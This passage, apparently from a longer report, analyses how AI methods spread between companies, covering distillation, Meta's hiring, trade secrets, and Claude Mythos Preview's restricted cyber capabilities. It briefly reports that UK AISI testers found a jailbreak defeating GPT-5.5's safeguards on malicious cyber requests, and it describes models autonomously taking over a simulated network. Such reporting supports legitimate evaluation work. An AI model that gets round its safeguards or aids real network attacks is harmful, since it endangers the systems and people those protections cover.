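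GCHQ had much stronger control over its staff. In 1982, six years after his own paper, Diffie asked Ellis in a pub how Ellis had invented the method, and Ellis replied, "that is what you did." AI companies also have confidentiality agreements, but their researchers can take their general knowledge to a competitor, while GCHQ's mathematicians had few other places to do such work.

AI is more like the atomic bomb than like cryptography because it depends on scarce materials. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb worked. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that former Manhattan Project scientists argued there was "no secret to be kept". Even with information from spies, the Soviet Union took until 1949 to test its own bomb. It admitted that uranium it acquired around the end of the war saved it at least a year. Part of the four-year lag therefore came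 from a shortage of material, just as a shortage of chips can hold back an AI developer that already knows the method.

GCHQ's main advantage was that outsiders did not know its result was possible, and an AI company loses that advantage when it releases a model. OpenAI kept that advantage for perhaps ten months before announcing o1. GCHQ's shortest lead over outside researchers was more than twice as long, but it had far less competition. Cocks recalled that very few people outside government worked on cryptography professionally in 1973, whereas several of OpenAI's rivals were pursuing the same goal.

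## Copying through a model's outputs: the distillation dispute of 2025 and 2026

A developer can gain some of a leading model's capability by training its own model on the leading model's outputs, even if the leader's training method stays secret. This is called distillation. Since early 2025, American companies and government agencies have accused Chinese developers of doing it on a large scale. Distillation has probably shortened the lag of Chinese models by some months, but nobody has measured how many.

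### How distillation works

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then drawing one of them. In the original form of distillation, a developer feeds the same text to a strong model, the teacher, and a weaker one, the student. It then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The training minimises

loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

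where the sum runs over all words *w*, *p(w)* is the teacher's probability for a word and *q(w)* is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the technique to Google researchers who designed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. She heads a Georgetown University research centre and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

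A chatbot's customers normally see only the words it writes, so a rival uses a simpler procedure. The rival collects questions, records the chatbot's answers, discards the poor ones and trains its own model to predict the rest word by word. The dispute is about this procedure, although Epoch AI considers it inaccurate to call it distillation.

Written words carry less information than probabilities. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "good" 50% of the time, "great" 30% and "dull" 20%. The original technique gives the student all three figures, while a written answer contains only one of the words. An estimate of the 20% would typically be off by about 4 percentage points after 100 answers, and reducing the error to 1 point would take 1,600. Students need far fewer examples of each sentence than this suggests, because what they learn from one sentence carries over to others.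 A rival still has to collect a lot of text, however.

A company that distils its own models can get better results by letting the student attempt a problem and using the teacher's probabilities to correct each word of the attempt. In Alibaba's tests on its Qwen3 models, this gave a score of 74.4% on the AIME mathematics exam, compared with 55.0% after training on ready-made answers.

### Why the method stays secret

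The teacher's answers don't reveal its data mix, the order of its training stages or settings such as those DeepSeek published for R1, but a developer can train the student without them. If the teacher's solutions often include a second check, the student learns to check too, and its developer doesn't have to find out which rewards produce that habit.

Copying the habit also takes less compute than discovering it. In reinforcement learning, a model that solves a problem one time in a hundred needs an average of a hundred attempts to produce one success, while a teacher that solves it half the time needs only two. The student can also learn from every word of the teacher's solution, whereas reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for the whole answer. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now spend more than half of their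 compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A developer that copies the results avoids much of that computation.

A model's outputs can still reveal some of the training method. Training data are part of that method, and Toner notes that distillation may let a developer recreate a competitor's data. A strong model can also give advice on training. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic alleges Alibaba used Anthropic's model Claude for research on reinforcement learning and model architecture. Claude's advice would presumably reflect published research more than Anthropic's private methods.

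### The allegations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, soon after R1's release. A US House of Representatives committee concluded that year that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models to create R1, as Mahmood (2026) recalled in testimony to the same committee. *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to the House again in February 2026, alleging that DeepSeek kept trying to distil leading models and that most such activity came from China.

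Anthropic gave far more detail the same month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, evading its ban on commercial use in China. The prompts concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

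Anthropic has since reported much larger numbers:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Disclosed February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Disclosed February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Disclosed February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12 million | 14 days in July 2026 |

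The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't simply be added. All the counts are Anthropic's own, and nobody has verified them independently, as the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Some of the traffic may also have had another purpose, since Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers.

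On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and claimed that it makes development significantly faster, but they did not quantify the time saved.

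Part of the agencies' account of DeepSeek can't be right as written. They say DeepSeek distilled models including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeepSeek's later updates to R1 and V3 might explain the mention of Claude 3.7, but GPT-5 wasn't released until August, after the period the agencies gave. The mistake is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, but it doesn't refute the broader charge. The advisory is also not fully independent of the companies' complaints, since Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed hard for the investigation.

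Other evidence supports the charge but doesn't show how much distillation matters. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but a model can learn to do that from web pages. Researchers have also compared which unusual words and phrases different models use often. Epoch AI says the results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found that distilling American models had spread from research into industry (published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

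### China's reply

The Chinese commerce ministry denied the agencies' allegations and countered that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report of one example, in which the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its model Inkling. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so Thinking Machines did not have to evade access limits, the practice the American companies chiefly object to.

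At a meeting in July 2026, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to the Reuters report. Distillation is legal, and American developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic base their complaint on their terms of service, which forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build a competing model.

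### How much a student learns

The clearest public measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI lists the results on two mathematics tests and GPQA, the set of difficult science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per word | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
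| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept 91% of R1's score on AIME with about a twentieth of R1's total parameters. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each word. The smallest student kept only 36% of R1's AIME score, and on the science questions it scored not far above the 25% that guessing would give. The students had some ability before distillation, so their scores don't all come from R1. Hindustan Times reports that one small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on R1's examples.

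These experiments show that a teacher model's written text is enough for distillation. (According to Epoch AI's essay, the experiments used the teacher's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on examples.) But DeepSeek had an easier task than an outsider would, because it owned the teacher and could collect as much of its reasoning as it liked.

DeepSeek's distillation also needed surprisingly little data. Its 800,000 examples contained about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in all. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming at least 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens, though the length is a guess. Even at 1,000 tokens each, the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic reported would contain 13 billion tokens, about three times as many as DeepSeek used. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek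 would contain only 1.5 billion tokens even at 10,000 each, so they are a weak explanation for DeepSeek's progress up to then. All of these amounts are less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain V3-Base, so a distiller still has to build or obtain a good base model.

Distillation also transfers some skills much better than others. Epoch AI finds that a Qwen model distilled from R1 would otherwise have needed several times as much pretraining compute to reach the same score on GPQA, but at least a hundred times as much on MATH. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts. A distilled model can therefore look closer to its teacher on popular tests than it is in general use. ASIS International reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, similarly warned in an April 2026 memo of products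 that only appear to match American models on selected benchmarks.

Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that a student model usually also has to learn from its own trial and error, through reinforcement learning, to reason well across many kinds of task. A follower that relies on distillation must therefore still build training environments and pay for large runs, or it will depend on the leader again for the next advance.

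### How many months does it save?

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut compute several-fold across a broad range of skills, but not the tenfold that many Chinese developers would need to make up for their shortage of compute. Besides R1, its evidence is Olmo 3's saving in training text and OpenAI's mini models. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model plausibly has several times fewer parameters. The estimate can only be rough, because savings in data or parameters are not the same as savings in compute.

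A saving in compute can be turned into months by asking how long the follower would otherwise take to make it up. If its effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows *g*-fold a year, then a *k*-fold saving is worth

months saved = 12 × ln k / ln g

On the trend used earlier, better methods halve the compute required every eight months, which makes a given amount of compute worth 2.8 times as much after a year. The growth in the compute itself is an assumption here:

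| Saving from distillation | Compute doubles each year | Compute quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4.8 months | 3.4 months |
| Threefold | 7.6 months | 5.4 months |
| Fivefold | 11.1 months | 8.0 months |

Distillation saves more time for a follower whose supply of chips is growing more slowly. These figures are probably too high for a developer that does most of its own training, because they are calculated as if the saving applied to every skill and every stage of training.

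An estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington implies a similar range. Hindustan Times puts Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones and reports Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation. Distillation would therefore shorten the gap by a little under three to six months. The article does not explain how Khan calculated his estimate, so its agreement with the table is only weak support.

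SCSP published a report on distillation in October 2026. Its web version gives no figure for how far Chinese models would lag without distillation, and notes that benchmark data alone can't show how much of their gains came from copying and how much from China's own engineering. It does show that Chinese models' ECI scores were about 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 that November. These values are approximate readings from Epoch AI's chart.

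That timing fits poorly with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", after most of the narrowing had happened, and the gap then grew while the campaigns continued. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown more without the campaigns. Still, the record fits better with Toner's view that distillation helps somewhat but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers follow so closely. Anthropic attributes their progress "in significant part" to capabilities taken from American models. It also advocates export controls, and the case for those is stronger if Chinese developers can't keep up through their own innovation.

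ByteDance may eventually provide a better test. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other developers' models and acknowledged that this was making it fall behind, Hindustan Times reports. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites his reported reason: by copying Claude, ByteDance could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever overtake. If ByteDance's models slip by several months relative to those of developers that still distil, that would support an estimate like Khan's. The comparison would be imperfect, because ByteDance's other revenue lets it offer weaker models for a while.

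### What the leaders can do

A leading developer can hide its model's reasoning, restrict who may use the model, or delay its release.

Hiding a model's reasoning protects the most useful training material. OpenAI has done this since o1. In 2026 Anthropic tightened its own protection by limiting the movement of reasoning records between accounts, training filters to recognise attempts to extract them, and charging for some of the requests it blocks. On 12 October it announced that distillers were obtaining 90% to 99% less reasoning than before (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*).

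This is the best evidence that a defence works, but it is limited. Anthropic measured the fall itself, and only on its own platform. Distillers may have moved to other companies' models, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that Anthropic doesn't know how long its measures will hold. The number of exchanges that remain matters more than the percentage fall. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90%, 15 million would remain, more than Anthropic first reported for MiniMax. A 99% fall would leave 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. Nobody has yet shown that the defences delayed or weakened a follower's next model.

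The new restrictions also burden honest customers. Some software developers had to rewrite their products to work within them. Anthropic says its filters wrongly block fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand, but on a hypothetical service with 100 million legitimate requests a day, that could still mean up to 100,000 wrongly blocked requests daily. Customers may have to pay for those requests. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic might give up 5–7% of its revenue.

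Restricting access by country or identity has worked less well. A House committee found that Chinese users kept their access through intermediaries after American laboratories tightened their controls, according to ASIS International. Developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which checks on new accounts can't prevent. Stricter checks catch more distillers but turn away more legitimate users, and Toner warns that overdoing them could make American companies less competitive. The three agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That could spoil a rival's training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

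Epoch AI notes that leading developers could keep their strongest models internal or offer them only to selected customers. This is the surest defence against distillation, because a rival can't distil a model without access to its outputs. The length of the delay depends on what the rival could do on its own, as it did during the months when OpenAI kept o1 hidden.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival can match a leader's model five months after its release using distillation, or nine months after its completion without it. The rival catches up five months after completion if the leader releases the model at once, and eight months after if the leader waits three months. Waiting six months gains the leader only one more month, because the rival catches up without distillation at nine months. During the wait, the leader loses sales and customer feedback. If another laboratory releases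 an equally strong model in that time, rivals can distil that one instead.

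## Meta's hiring of 2025: methods that travel with staff

In the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 model disappointed, Meta hired dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals. Nine months later it released Muse Spark, which trailed the leading models by about two months. The recruits could bring their experience of building the best models of the time, though they could not lawfully bring code or documents. It is hard to establish how much of Meta's recovery depended on rivals' secrets, because Meta was also spending heavily on chips and pay.

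### Who moved, and when

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and claimed that Maverick, the mid-sized version, beat GPT-4o on many benchmarks. Maverick did much worse in independent tests. Meta had tuned special versions of the model for the benchmarks it reported, then released different ones to the public. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later admitted that the "results were fudged a little bit" (quoted in Williams, 2026, *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*).

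In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 30 June Mark Zuckerberg announced 11 recruits in a memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) printed in full. By the count of Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the start-up Sesame. Between them they had worked on most of the steps in building a model:

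| Recruit | Came from | Earlier work, according to the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Pretraining for Gemini; led Gopher and Chinchilla |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | GPT-4 and o3; led work on synthetic data |
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | o1-mini and o3; led a post-training group |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
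| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Running finished models efficiently |

Zhao became the new group's chief scientist in July, according to *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025). By August Meta had more than 50 new researchers. *Meet TBD Lab, Meta’s Superintelligence SWAT Team*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that at least 18 people had come from OpenAI and describes at least two pay packages worth $1 billion over several years.

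By then, Williams writes, the new team had started on a model code-named Avocado, which apparently became Muse Spark. Meta finished pretraining it by the end of December. The company planned to release the model in March but postponed the release because the model did worse than rivals' models on internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026.

Meta's public account fits this timeline. On release day, Wang wrote that the company had begun rebuilding everything nine months earlier, with new infrastructure, architecture and data pipelines (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). That puts the start in July 2025, when the recruits were arriving. Wang did not credit any rival's methods, but a company worried about lawsuits would be unlikely to do so. OpenAI's head of research told his staff that the departures felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen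 something". He was describing the loss of colleagues, so his remark is not evidence that they took files.

### How close Meta came

Muse Spark scores 155.1 in Epoch AI's index. The first models to score higher were Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) and GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9), both released on 5 February 2026, so the lag was two months. That figure is sensitive to small differences in score. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, scored only 0.9 points less than Muse Spark, so if Muse Spark's true level were one point lower, its lag would be almost four months.

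The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that Muse Spark scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick a year earlier. Part of the increase came from reasoning, which Maverick lacked.

Muse Spark was weaker at practical work. Meta acknowledged gaps in coding and in long autonomous tasks, and Williams suspected that the benchmark scores overstated the model's usefulness. He thought the new team had not yet mastered post-training, though Meta had hired people who had led such work elsewhere. If he was right, some post-training skill belonged to whole teams, and hiring individual members did not transfer it.

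Meta's lag then grew, to about six months by the time it released Muse Spark 1.2 in August. The recruits' knowledge of their old employers' methods may have been going out of date, but Meta was also putting effort into a larger model, Muse Wonder, which it released on 12 October. Wang called this model and its fuller version "true frontier models" in an interview with Griffin (2026), in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*. The researcher Nathan Lambert broadly agreed. In Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, he placed them behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with the best from OpenAI and Google. (Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private until 15 October, when it released an open version, described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).)

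Zuckerberg's memo had set the goal of reaching the frontier in "the next year or so". On Lambert's assessment, it took 15 months.

### What the recruits contributed

More compute cannot explain most of the first recovery. Meta already had plenty of chips when Llama 4 failed, and it planned $64–72 billion of capital spending for 2025, up from $28 billion in 2023. Meta also deliberately kept Muse Spark small. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the new pretraining method matches Llama 4 Maverick's ability with less than a tenth of the compute.

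This saving can be converted into time. On the trend used in earlier sections, the compute required for a given performance halves every eight months, so a tenfold saving represents

8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 27 months of progress

The two models came out 12 months apart, so Meta kept up with the trend and made up roughly another 15 months. Those 15 months include better data, any published methods its old team had missed, and anything the new team discovered itself, so only part of the gain can have come from rivals' secrets. Meta estimated the saving by extrapolating from small models, and nobody outside the company has checked the estimate.

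The published part was probably large. DeepSeek had explained in January 2025 how to train a reasoning model, yet Meta, with far more money, still had none to release that summer. According to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026), Muse Spark was Meta's first, and it came more than 14 months after DeepSeek's paper. Meta could read the method, but it seems to have lacked people who had already made such a method work at full size, or managers willing to give them the chips and time. Hands-on experience of this kind is tacit knowledge, which Meta's OPT-175B engineers had once acquired through a month of failed runs.

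The recruits' inside knowledge also had limits. Someone who left OpenAI in June 2025 might have known how the company was training GPT-5, which came out in August and scores 150 on Epoch AI's index. Muse Spark scored five points more, an improvement that took the leading companies six months. Unless the recruits also knew about research that improved models only in 2026, Meta had to make up the difference with its own work, published research, later hires or more compute.

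Meta's existing staff contributed too. Hindustan Times reports that members of the old Llama team worked with the recruits and that nine people from an infrastructure team moved into the new division. But in October Meta cut 600 people from its older AI units while the new team carried on, so it evidently didn't think its recovery depended on the people it laid off.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, argues that a leading model requires data, talent and compute. Compute probably mattered more for Muse Wonder than for Muse Spark. Zuckerberg described Muse Wonder as a much larger model, and ETV Bharat's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that Meta's AI-related investment could reach $145 billion in 2026.

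The recruits were most likely indispensable to the first nine months, mainly because they knew from experience which choices work in a large training run. Some of what they knew will have been their former employers' secrets. But a company with Meta's compute could have gained a great deal from them even if those employers had published everything, because it would still have needed someone to put the methods into practice.

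### How fast secrets reach rivals elsewhere

Few companies can spend as Meta did, so its case is a poor guide to how fast methods normally spread. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). He found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned how the finished product or process worked within about a year. They learned from departing employees, but also from suppliers, customers, patents, informal conversations between engineers, and taking products apart.

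Mansfield measured when rivals had the information, which is earlier than when they could use it. His figures are the firms' own estimates, so they leave out any leaks the firms didn't notice. Still, his figures are close to the 14 months that may have separated OpenAI's work on reasoning models from DeepSeek's paper. But DeepSeek seems to have worked out its method largely by experiment, so the similar timing doesn't mean that a leak was responsible.

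Data on movement between AI laboratories are poor. Keenable's *Since 2025, frontier-lab talent has flowed one way* (2026) lists 32 publicly reported moves between January 2025 and August 2026, including that of John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold project, from DeepMind to Anthropic. The true number must be much higher, because at least 28 people moved to Meta from OpenAI and DeepMind in one summer. At least 18 had come from OpenAI by August 2025, and Business Insider's *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team* (2025) found at least 10 previously unreported recruits from DeepMind in LinkedIn profiles. An unverified list of 44 members of Meta's team, described by NDTV, has similar proportions, with 40% from OpenAI and 20% from DeepMind.

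None of these sources reports what share of the people who know a particular method join a competitor each year, which would be the most useful figure.

In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris considered how much an insider knows that an outsider doesn't. He imagined choosing between a job at a leading AI company and a crystal ball showing everything he would know *n* months later, and guessed that the two would be equally useful to him when *n* was 2.5.

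The comparison does not mean that secrets last 2.5 months. The crystal ball would show him news from every company, including news about models nobody has built yet, while the job would give him one company's private information. A broad view of the near future can be worth as much as detailed knowledge of one company, even if some of that company's secrets last years.

Buck judged information by its use for safety, so he ranked knowledge of safety work and of how the companies behave highest, and algorithms and architecture lowest. He thinks details such as training settings have taught safety researchers little. A competitor would rank them very differently and might pay a great deal for those settings. His figure is therefore probably too low for competitors, although they hear industry gossip too. He says he is "not very sure" of it and would like someone to do a proper survey.

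### Compartments and non-competes

A company can limit what any one employee can take away. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that only dozens of people need to know the details of a given breakthrough, although thousands had access to the most important secrets at the time. Buck thinks that even with today's internal limits on access, a technical employee's access closes more than half of the gap between what a well-connected outsider knows and what the chief executive knows.

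Dividing knowledge of training methods between teams protects it best when only one person leaves. Meta hired specialists in pretraining, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and post-training within a few weeks, so it could combine knowledge that their former employers might have kept separate.

Aschenbrenner points to trading firms as proof that companies can keep valuable secrets. People in the industry told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet the firms stay ahead. But trading firms often pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months under non-compete clauses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based in California, which voids nearly all such clauses. Most American employees can also leave without a long notice period.

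British law allows non-competes if they are reasonable. According to press reports from April 2025, Google DeepMind used them to keep some staff in Britain from joining competitors for six months, or a year for some senior researchers, while still paying them.

How much time a non-compete gains depends on how soon the method would get out anyway. The formula for late publication, from the discussion of GPT-3, applies here too, with the length of the ban in place of the publishing delay:

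| Average wait for other routes | Gain from a 6-month ban | Gain from a 12-month ban |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.1 months | 3.8 months |
| 12 months | 4.7 months | 7.6 months |

When a method would spread within about four months, as happened with reasoning models after o1, doubling the length of the ban adds less than a month to the delay. The ban would still deprive the rival of a skilled engineer for the whole year, which may be more valuable to the former employer because skills go out of date more slowly than secrets.

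### What departing staff may take

American trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. An engineer who has learned to diagnose unstable training runs may use that skill anywhere, but may not copy the training code, the internal reports or the dataset.

Specific facts that an employee remembers are harder to classify. Suppose a researcher knows that her former employer spent six months on a technique that failed. That knowledge can be a trade secret even if she never wrote it down, and it could spare her new employer the same six months. DeepSeek would have benefited from such a warning about scoring each step of a model's reasoning. But the researcher's old employer would struggle to prove that she had passed on what she knew, because her new colleagues would see only a suggestion to try something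 else. Courts also can't easily stop her from taking the job. California rejects the argument that a former employee will inevitably use what she knows, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 requires evidence of threatened misuse beyond her knowledge of the secret.

Copied files leave better evidence than methods that staff remember. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year while building ties with technology companies in China. Google discovered this only in late 2023. Police arrested him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The files described the chips and software behind Google's AI data centres. They could have helped a developer expand its computing capacity,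 but they were not instructions for training a particular model.

Aschenbrenner treated Ding's arrest as a sign of much wider theft. He claimed that the leading companies' unpublished methods could soon be worth a tenfold or greater increase in compute, and that China would obtain them unless security improved greatly. On the trend above, a tenfold advantage amounts to a 27-month lead, far longer than the measured lag of Chinese models. The secrets may have leaked, as he feared, or they may never have been worth that much. The lag and a single conviction aren't enough to tell which.

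xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how difficult it is to hold the new employer responsible. In September 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its engineers to obtain secrets about its Grok models and data centres, and alleged that some of them had copied source code before leaving. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint, while allowing xAI to file an amended version. The judge found that xAI had described misconduct by its former employees but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to take the material or used it after they arrived.

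## Claude Mythos Preview: how soon others matched a model held back for its hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could take over a simulated company network without human help. Anthropic let only selected partners use it. OpenAI released a model of similar ability before the end of the month, but by early December no open-weight model was known to have clearly matched Mythos Preview's April results. Defenders used this time to find thousands of serious flaws in important software. Companies fixed many flaws in their own products, but open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic found in their software.

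### What Anthropic withheld

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software, so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) in their code before attackers had a comparable tool. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

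Anthropic also kept the training method secret, but unlike OpenAI in the months before o1, it disclosed the result, so every rival learned in April that such a model was possible. Restricting access mainly stopped customers from misusing the model and competitors from training on its answers.

There may have been no special hacking method to protect. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has raised the possibility that hacking ability is a by-product of general progress in reasoning, coding and autonomy. If so, a rival would acquire it just by building a better general model.

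### How soon OpenAI caught up

AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack.

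| Model | Attempts finished | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, first test | 2 of 10 | Not given |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight), July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Strongest US models, July | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

In AISI's May update, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in April. By May, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the newer version of Mythos Preview had also finished AISI's second range, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

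Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score this closely. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for a model that finishes 3 of 10, and 3% to 56% for one that finishes 2 of 10. On AISI's separate set of expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, so there is no sign that GPT-5.5 was weaker than the April version of Mythos Preview.

Withholding Mythos Preview cannot have delayed GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within four weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and a leading model takes months to train and test, so OpenAI must already have been far along in developing it when Anthropic made the announcement.

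GPT-5.5 was also available to the public, though with safeguards against malicious use. AISI's testers found a jailbreak that defeated them on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. A skilled attacker might therefore have had a tool comparable to Mythos Preview within weeks. Sceptics reply, as Epoch AI notes, that GPT-5.5's launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence against the worst fears, but the safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have needed time to learn to use the model.

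### How far behind open-weight models are at hacking

Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored, so they need no jailbreak. AISI therefore describes the time open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier as preparation time for defenders. In July 2026 it estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

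The July estimate is based on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks. A data analyst might manage some of them, while others need a security expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (Zhipu AI) released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

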